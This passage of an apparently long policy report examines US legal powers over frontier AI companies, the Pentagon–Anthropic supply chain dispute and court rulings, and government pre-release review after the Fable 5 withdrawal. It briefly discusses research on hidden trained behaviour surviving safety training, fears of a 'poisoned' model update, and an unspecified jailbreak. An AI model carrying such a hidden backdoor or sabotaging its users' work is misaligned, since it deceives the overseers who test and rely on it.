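| Civilian use | Power stations and bombs are separate products | The same model can serve both purposes |
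| Verification | Inspectors can measure and track the material | Outsiders can find a large data center but cannot easily tell what it is training |
| Deterrence | Each side threatens to retaliate after an attack | Each side threatens to sabotage the other's project before it succeeds |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear weapons in the materials it requires. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to fissile material and want governments to know where the chips are. But the theft of a model's weights is harder to notice than the theft of uranium, because the owner still has the original file.

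Cost is an argument against a state project. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US economic output at its peak, according to The New Atlantis. The same share today would be about $100 billion a year. The Harrises put the big cloud companies' expected spending on infrastructure in 2025 at $300 billion, most of it for AI. No company in 1942 would have paid for a bomb it could not sell, but AI companies don't need the government's money to build their technology. The brothers argue that the companies do need it for security and for research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund.

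Officials would also find it harder to control the use of a superintelligence than that of a nuclear weapon. As the Harrises point out, the operators of a nuclear weapon decide little more than where to aim it and whether to launch. Someone with access to a superintelligence could ask it for almost anything, so officials would have to supervise each instruction as well as who has access.

Verification is a problem for both arms control and deterrence. Everyone the Harrises consulted agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much energy to hide. But an observer who can see the data center cannot tell whether its computers are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. The brothers estimate that chips that could reliably report this to a foreign inspector are years away. Nuclear deterrence does not depend on such fine judgments, because a missile attack is hard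 to mistake for anything else. A country that relied on sabotage would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether its rival was getting close to superintelligence, and if it was wrong, it might bomb a data center that was only serving customers.

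## What US law lets the government compel, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A president who believed frontier AI was a strategic weapon would still need legal authority to control it. Congress has not given the executive branch general control of AI companies, so officials have to use powers Congress granted for other purposes, such as supplying the Korean War or keeping foreign spies out of military computers.

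### The Defense Production Act

The best-known power in the Defense Production Act is the priority order. The president has delegated it to several departments, including Defense and Commerce, which can require a company to accept a defense contract and fill it before its other work. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The Pentagon routinely uses these orders for ordinary military goods, and it could use one to make an AI company serve the armed forces first when computing power is short. The president can also allocate scarce materials and facilities, which might include chips, but must make special findings before controlling the general civilian market.

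It is much less clear whether the act could force a company to change a model. The regulations let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Suppose the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's Claude without the company's limits on use. Officials could say they wanted an existing product and were only removing two contract clauses. Anthropic could reply that those clauses were part of its regular terms. If the model itself had learned to refuse certain tasks, the government would need Anthropic to retrain it, and the company could argue that it did not sell the retrained version.

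No court has settled this. The nearest precedent is a case under a different law, the All Writs Act of 1789. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected that the government could not force it to write code. The next month the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the request, so no higher court ruled.

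The act also lets the president demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, to assess what industry can supply for defense. President Biden relied on this power for his 2023 reporting rules.

### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before anyone sends certain technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner inside the United States. The department can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. The act exempts these decisions from most ordinary court review, although a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional.

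Export controls formally restrict only foreigners' access. They do not let officials decide what Americans may use at home, and they generally exclude information that is already public. But a company that sells access over the internet and cannot tell which customers are foreign may have to cut off everyone, including Americans, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Procurement and supply chain risk

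The government can decline to buy a product, or buy it only on its own terms. Two laws also let it exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk", and their wording mattered a great deal to Anthropic.

Congress passed the older one, Section 3252 of the military code, in 2010 because it feared attacks on military networks through imported technology. The law defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. If a supplier poses that risk, the defense secretary can keep it out of such systems. Before acting, the secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which less intrusive measures the department considered.

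The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers agencies across the government. It refers to the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate its design. If the security need is urgent, an agency head can act first and hear the supplier's objections afterward. A supplier challenging an exclusion must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

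### Classification, secrecy and surveillance orders

Under the executive order that governs most secrets, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They can classify work that a company does for the NSA, but not discoveries that the company funds itself. The government can impose an invention secrecy order on private work only when someone applies for a patent.

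The exception is the Atomic Energy Act, whose "born secret" rule also covers private work. If a model produced a nuclear weapon design, the design could be restricted data. The method for training the model would not be, because the act covers only nuclear weapons, the material for them and nuclear power.

Surveillance orders are the main tool intelligence agencies can use directly against companies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a temporary law that Congress has renewed several times, lets the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence direct communications providers to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. An AI company that stores its users' conversations may well count as a provider, since Congress widened the definition in 2024. The FBI can also demand basic customer records with a national security letter, which usually forbids the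 company to tell the customer. These orders give the agencies data, as they did with Yahoo, but no control over what a model does or when a company releases it.

### Seizure and compensation

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to give such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its will. Congress had earlier considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes.

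A president who wanted to take over an AI company would therefore look for a statute. The Defense Production Act once allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. A law on military conscription still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress wrote that law with factories in mind. Applying it to a company's model weights would be a bold reading, and applying it to research staff even more so.

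The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes. This is usually the market value, which would be enormous for a leading AI company. But the government rarely has to pay when a regulation only lowers a business's value. This gives officials another reason to prefer soft nationalization to a takeover.

Congress could change the statutes. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a Department of Energy program to test the most advanced models. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model and hand over its weights on request, or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The energy secretary would then draw up a plan for permanent oversight, with options for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The secretary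 would have to consider "potential nationalization" as one of those options. The bill would not nationalize anything or authorize nationalization, but its testing program would give the department some authority over the release of models.

### Free speech

The First Amendment is a separate obstacle because much of what AI companies produce is text and code. Courts rarely let the government block publication in advance, which is known as prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

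Mark and Scher (2025) apply these principles to AI in *Governing AI R&D*. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Both think the public interest requires limits on dangerous models, and they look for limits that courts would uphold.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, though the protection may be weaker in a company than in a university. They see a weaker case for model weights, which nobody reads or uses to explain an idea to a colleague. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and say the appeals court in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case denied that object code was speech. That overstates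 the ruling, because the judges expressed no opinion on object code, which Bernstein's case did not involve. Mark and Scher do acknowledge that a court might find a language model's working parts hard to separate from its speech, because the model's function is to produce expression.

Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for model releases if it had proper procedures, even if the First Amendment covered models. Courts have accepted some licensing of speech where the official must decide quickly and the applicant can soon go before a judge. But Congress would have to pass a law first, because the Supreme Court expects clear authorization for rules of such economic importance. Mark and Scher also worry that an agency following normal procedures would be too slow for AI.

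Classifying research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. If that is right, officials could more easily block the release of a finished model than of a paper explaining how to build one. A government that feared the spread of a method would then have good reason to ask researchers to keep it secret voluntarily.

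### Anthropic's two refusals

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested several of these powers within a few weeks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' emails and sworn statements.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic made them a special version, Claude Gov, and in July 2025 won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for these customers was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human supervision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical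 means of enforcing the limits.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

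On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. The dispute became public in January and February through press reports and an essay by Amodei. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's policy chief, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the department could not do without it.

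Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He ordered the supply chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even unrelated business. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

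### The designation

The department prepared its reasons afterward. In a four-page memorandum dated March 2, the next business day, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received it, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

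The memorandum also said Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations. Michael later said this referred to a December meeting where the company's leaders had said the department could call them in real time to request an exception to a restriction. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

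Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. On March 9, Anthropic sued in two courts. It told the D.C. Circuit that it did so because the department had designated it under both supply chain laws (Anthropic, 2026).

### Two courts, two answers

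In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation on March 26, but left the department free to stop buying Claude. By then the government's lawyers had backed away from Hegseth's ban on all business with the company. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they had assured the court that contractors could use Claude for other work. Contractors could even use it under a general license to write software for a military system, unless the department separately told them not to.

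The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government and refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

In her final ruling on August 27, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's model. In early March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off in mid-operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not reach a model once it was running on the department's systems. The government now argued instead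 that a future version might arrive "poisoned". The judge noted that outside cloud companies and the department tested each new version before using it, and that the record contained no explanation of why this testing would fail. The department also did not discuss any milder measures in its notices to Congress.

Anthropic lost one argument, which relied on Youngstown, the steel seizure case. It said the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products, but the district court found that the company had not shown this. Youngstown is a good defense against seizure, but it protects a company much less when its biggest customer stops buying.

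The ruling left the other designation in place. A week later Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company fit the act's definition of a risk.

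The courts differed partly because they applied different statutes. Judge Lin's required an "adversary" that might sabotage a system, which is a poor fit for an American supplier that disagrees openly. The D.C. Circuit's covered "any person" who might manipulate a product. The courts also disagreed about what had caused the designation. Judge Lin attributed it to Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) traces it to the company's refusal to relax its contract terms. The department's memorandum supports Judge Lin, since it repeatedly lists the public quarrel among its reasons. But Hegseth had set his deadline over the contract, and he would probably have acted against Anthropic even if Amodei had kept quiet.

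In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the appeals court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk.

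On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought they would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with contractors and agencies, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

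### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon's case starts from democratic control of the armed forces. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and voters can remove the president who commands it, but they did not elect Amodei. An aircraft maker does not choose where the air force flies its bombers, and an officer cannot stop mid-operation to call a supplier. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the department's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses".

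The department's concern about hidden changes is also reasonable. A company shapes a model's behavior in training, and buyers cannot tell from the weights how the model will behave. In 2024 Anthropic researchers deliberately trained hidden bad behavior into models, and it survived standard safety training. A supplier that strongly disapproved of a use could in theory train the next version to work against that use, and tests might miss the change. There is no evidence that Anthropic planned anything like this, and any other supplier could do the same.

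Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could simply have bought another company's product. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said so at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department change suppliers. A company that knows where its product fails has good reason to exclude uses that could kill people by mistake. If the government can ruin a supplier for saying no, its other suppliers will stop objecting, and officials will lose the warnings they most need. Anthropic argued similarly in its petition for a rehearing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

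The department is right that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations, but two contract clauses that Anthropic could not enforce technically were a weak veto. The department's concern about future versions of Claude justifies keeping it out of weapons, but not telling a contractor to stop using it for payroll, as Hegseth's first order did. Anthropic's position depends on the Pentagon having other suppliers, and Hegseth said he had many. If every frontier AI company insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon could not go elsewhere, and a few executives would in effect be setting military policy.

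### The intelligence agencies' part in the dispute

The dispute is strong evidence that defense leaders wanted final authority over how the government used a model, and were willing to hurt a company that refused to give it to them. Officials made the demand in a published memorandum and on social media, so readers don't have to infer it from motives or anonymous sources.

The dispute is much weaker evidence about the NSA or the CIA. Michael, the negotiator, was in charge of research and engineering, and the defense secretary and the president ordered the punishment. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence before a Section 3252 designation, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company. If intelligence officials had been driving the decision, the assessment would have been an obvious place for them to take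 part.

One of Anthropic's two refusals concerned surveillance, which is the NSA's work. But the company's terms already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, the agency's main task, and the evidence in the California case does not show that the NSA asked for the limit on surveilling Americans to be removed. In April, the NSA had reportedly begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model while the department was telling judges that it could not trust the company.

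The Pentagon also did not ask to choose what Anthropic trained or when it released a model to the public. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to such a demand, because supplying Claude without restrictions might have required retraining it, but he did not carry out the threat. Even when the government's lawyers said they feared a sabotaged update, the department chose to remove Claude from its systems rather than put its own people in charge of the training.

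## Government review of AI models before release

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how the military could use a model it already had. In the summer of 2026, other officials took up whether and when new models should reach customers. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited companies to show the government their models most capable of hacking before releasing them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced two models off the market.

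### Civilian testing before the order

Until then CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, did most of the government's publicly known work on unreleased models. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not cover other frontier companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. CAISI could tell a company about a weakness in its model but could not make the company delay the release.

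Some members of Congress wanted the intelligence agencies to see new models too. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for them to lack early access, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), though he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department. By late June, CAISI, the civilian center, seemed to be losing influence. On June 26, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the national cyber director and the White House's head of science policy about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

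### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order gave officials 60 days to create a voluntary framework and a classified test of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks. Because the threshold is secret, a developer learns whether its model qualifies only if officials choose to share the result.

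Under the framework set out in the Federal Register, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before the model's first limited release, which goes to partners chosen by both the developer and the government. The public launch may come much later.

Most of the order is about defense. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Early access for trusted partners fits this defensive purpose.

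The order also changed which agencies were in charge. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) had to design the test and the framework. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. But the NSA director's decision does not bind developers. The order attaches no duty or penalty to a covered frontier model, so a company may release one without a preview.

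Section 3(c) is the main evidence that the government has no power to block a release under the order. It provides that nothing in the order's section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This stops officials from using that section as the source of a licensing power, but it does not forbid them to use another law. A White House official therefore overstated the clause's effect in later telling Axios that the order bars such a requirement. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing statutory powers and prevents anyone from suing the government to enforce the order. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without violating the order, and Anthropic could not have relied on Section 3(c) in court.

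### How the government took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking and block those that look suspicious. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

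Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Accounts differ on how the White House found out. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials on June 11 during a call scheduled about something else. Axios reported that Amazon called officials to share its findings, and that at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Fortune's sources were familiar with Amazon and may have wanted its part to look accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that fears that people in China had gained unauthorized access to the model also reportedly influenced the decision.

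On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to Axios' source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat". The export control letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The letter required a license for any foreign national to use the models. The legal site Lawfare called the likely legal basis "facially plausible". An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that the details of the order fit that basis badly. One rule the letter cited concerns military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. The letter also did not explain how the models would be useful to military intelligence.

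Anthropic objected that the government had described the jailbreak only verbally, and that it amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model had identified several flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it.

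Anthropic, which showed Moussouris the report, had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But its claim about other models is specific enough for outsiders to check. The company also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If these claims are right, the jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw the model. The government may have had evidence it did not share, for example about Chinese access. A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios a different explanation, complaining of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness". The source said "this would have never happened" if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

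Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier and wider access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Its staff would work alongside government testers, and it would set aside computing power for government tests and research. Some of this continued existing work, and Anthropic had helped officials develop the approach in the June 2 order. But it made the new promises while its best products were off the market, so they are weak evidence of what it would have offered freely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his side had worked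 with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block a model, as long as Congress created a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed the model at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need government approval for each customer. The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies.

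OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", while Axios reported that the government had approved it. Approval would have given officials a veto over OpenAI's customers, whereas sharing the names would only have kept them informed.

OpenAI said that the most powerful version, Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not produce a working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety policy, though it acknowledged that such tests could miss some dangers.

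CAISI did more testing before the public launch on July 9, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Neither OpenAI nor the White House cited any law that required the delay. The White House official who denied giving permission also told Axios that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That statement seems to conflict with Lutnick's post a week earlier about approving Fable 5.

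### The framework that the White House did not publish

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline and kept it private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the hacking test but not the framework. An official said the White House would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

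On August 4 officials showed the final version to invited companies, but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Even the companies that had seen the rules were mostly working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). What outsiders know comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings, chiefly in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). By their account, it works roughly as follows:

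- A covered frontier model is a closed model, one whose weights the company keeps private, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment. Only some employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, so no single office is in charge.
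- Open-weight models are exempt, and nothing in the framework restricts them once they are out.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. This would give the government little influence over training, because the developer would already have made most of its decisions. The NSA's control is also limited because several agencies take part in the review. Its director decides which models qualify but does not run the whole process.

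The exemption for open-weight models is odd if the aim is to keep hacking tools from criminals, because nobody can withdraw these models after release the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. The government's limited power over foreign developers may partly explain the exemption. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. But the exemption also covers American developers. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

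The secrecy drew complaints from people who otherwise disagree about AI rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Semafor also reported that companies that had not been briefed might not join the framework because they knew too little about it.

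There is a good case for keeping the test secret, since it might show foreign agencies which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. An enemy would probably learn less from the rules on who reviews a model, how reviewers protect its developer's secrets and what happens if they disagree. The framework also has no process for telling the public about incidents that unreleased models cause. Axios connected this gap to a recent breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

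Representative Lori Trahan cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would instead put a civilian body in charge of overseeing frontier AI.

### What the NSA means by access

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he did not explain what kind of access he meant. According to Defense One, it could mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a version inside a government system, or getting access to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba said many conversations with frontier companies were under way, but he did not name the companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. His remarks also did not show that the preview program was fully running.

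Current and former officials told the New York Times, as Defense One reported, that the NSA was already using Mythos on other networks besides China's, both to test the defenses of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of Russia, North Korea and Iran. In June, the Commerce Department's export controls temporarily cut off parts of the agency from Mythos 5. If the NSA had been behind those controls, it would probably have protected its own access first.

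### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the wider effort. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton's Super Intelligence Force includes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who had negotiated with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

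Trump gave the group the broad task of coordinating federal work on AI and keeping the United States in the lead. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group had formally adopted a charter by October 15. It started with a 120-day deadline, which would fall in mid-February 2027 if the count began on October 15. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

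The group Clayton chairs concentrated at first on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly, according to Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*. A group that relies on current law has only the powers its members already have. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and the Pentagon can decide whose models it buys. Most of the named members run bodies that have nothing to do with espionage, so Clayton's position as chair does not by itself put the group under the control of the intelligence agencies. But a company that ignored the group's request for incident reports would be refusing several officials, each of whom could cause it trouble.

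VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" played a part in Trump's choice of Clayton. Trump may also simply have wanted Clayton, whom one person quoted by Gold called "hyper-competent".

### The report of rejected models

In an article of December 6, VandeHei claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them, and that "the administration has rejected or pulled back several models". "The administration" could mean the White House or the Commerce Department, so the article does not support the claim that the NSA has rejected models. VandeHei cites no source for either claim, not even an anonymous one, and does not name the models or give dates.

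Some of this may have been reported before. "Pulled back" would naturally describe Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and perhaps the limits on GPT-5.6. "Rejected" is more serious, because it suggests that a company offered a model for review and officials turned it down. If they did, the release decision was not entirely the company's, contrary to what the White House had maintained in July. "Slows" could mean much less, because thorough testing takes time and a company that waits for the results will launch later even if nobody has ordered it to wait.

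Two days later the NSA told Axios in a statement that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that its work with the companies let them develop AI "at full speed with confidence". The passages Lotz quotes do not mention model reviews or rejected models. An agency could delay one release by a week and still believe it was not slowing down technology in general, so the statement only weakly denies the first claim and does not address the second.

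VandeHei's account is plausible after the events of June, and he does not seem to have wanted to embarrass the NSA, since he called its approach "smart, proactive thinking". But the account is a single article, and he names no model that anyone could check.

### A licensing system or a voluntary check

Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, and Adam Thierer think the government has created a licensing system in practice. The White House describes a voluntary security check that leaves each release decision to the company. Which description is more accurate depends on what a company would lose by refusing the check.

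| What officials asked for | Legal force of the request | Likely cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by CAISI | None | Small, since CAISI has no power to punish a company |
| A 30-day preview under the order | None | Uncertain, perhaps loss of goodwill and of a say in choosing partners |
| A limited release of GPT-5.6 | None that officials cited | Probably a long delay, given what had just happened to Anthropic |
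| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | None until the export control letter arrived | Two models off the market for 18 days |

The clearest test so far came on June 12, when Anthropic refused officials' request to withdraw a model and they compelled it to do so within hours. The government said it would not have issued the order if Anthropic had acted, which makes the connection between refusal and punishment hard to deny. One person familiar with the events told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, which would first make sure that the government's own defenses were ready. If the administration applied this requirement consistently, it would be a licensing rule.

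Some evidence also supports the voluntary account. Officials knew that Fable 5 was coming and let Anthropic release it. They acted only after Amazon and other companies raised an alarm, which makes the episode look more like a product recall than a license application. Anthropic and OpenAI could both sell their models widely within three weeks of the restrictions. The official who wanted Mythos-class models to go through the administration also told Axios that other models fell below that bar. The August framework depends on companies' wish to stay in the government's "good graces", as a source put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), but losing goodwill is a much smaller penalty than losing a product.

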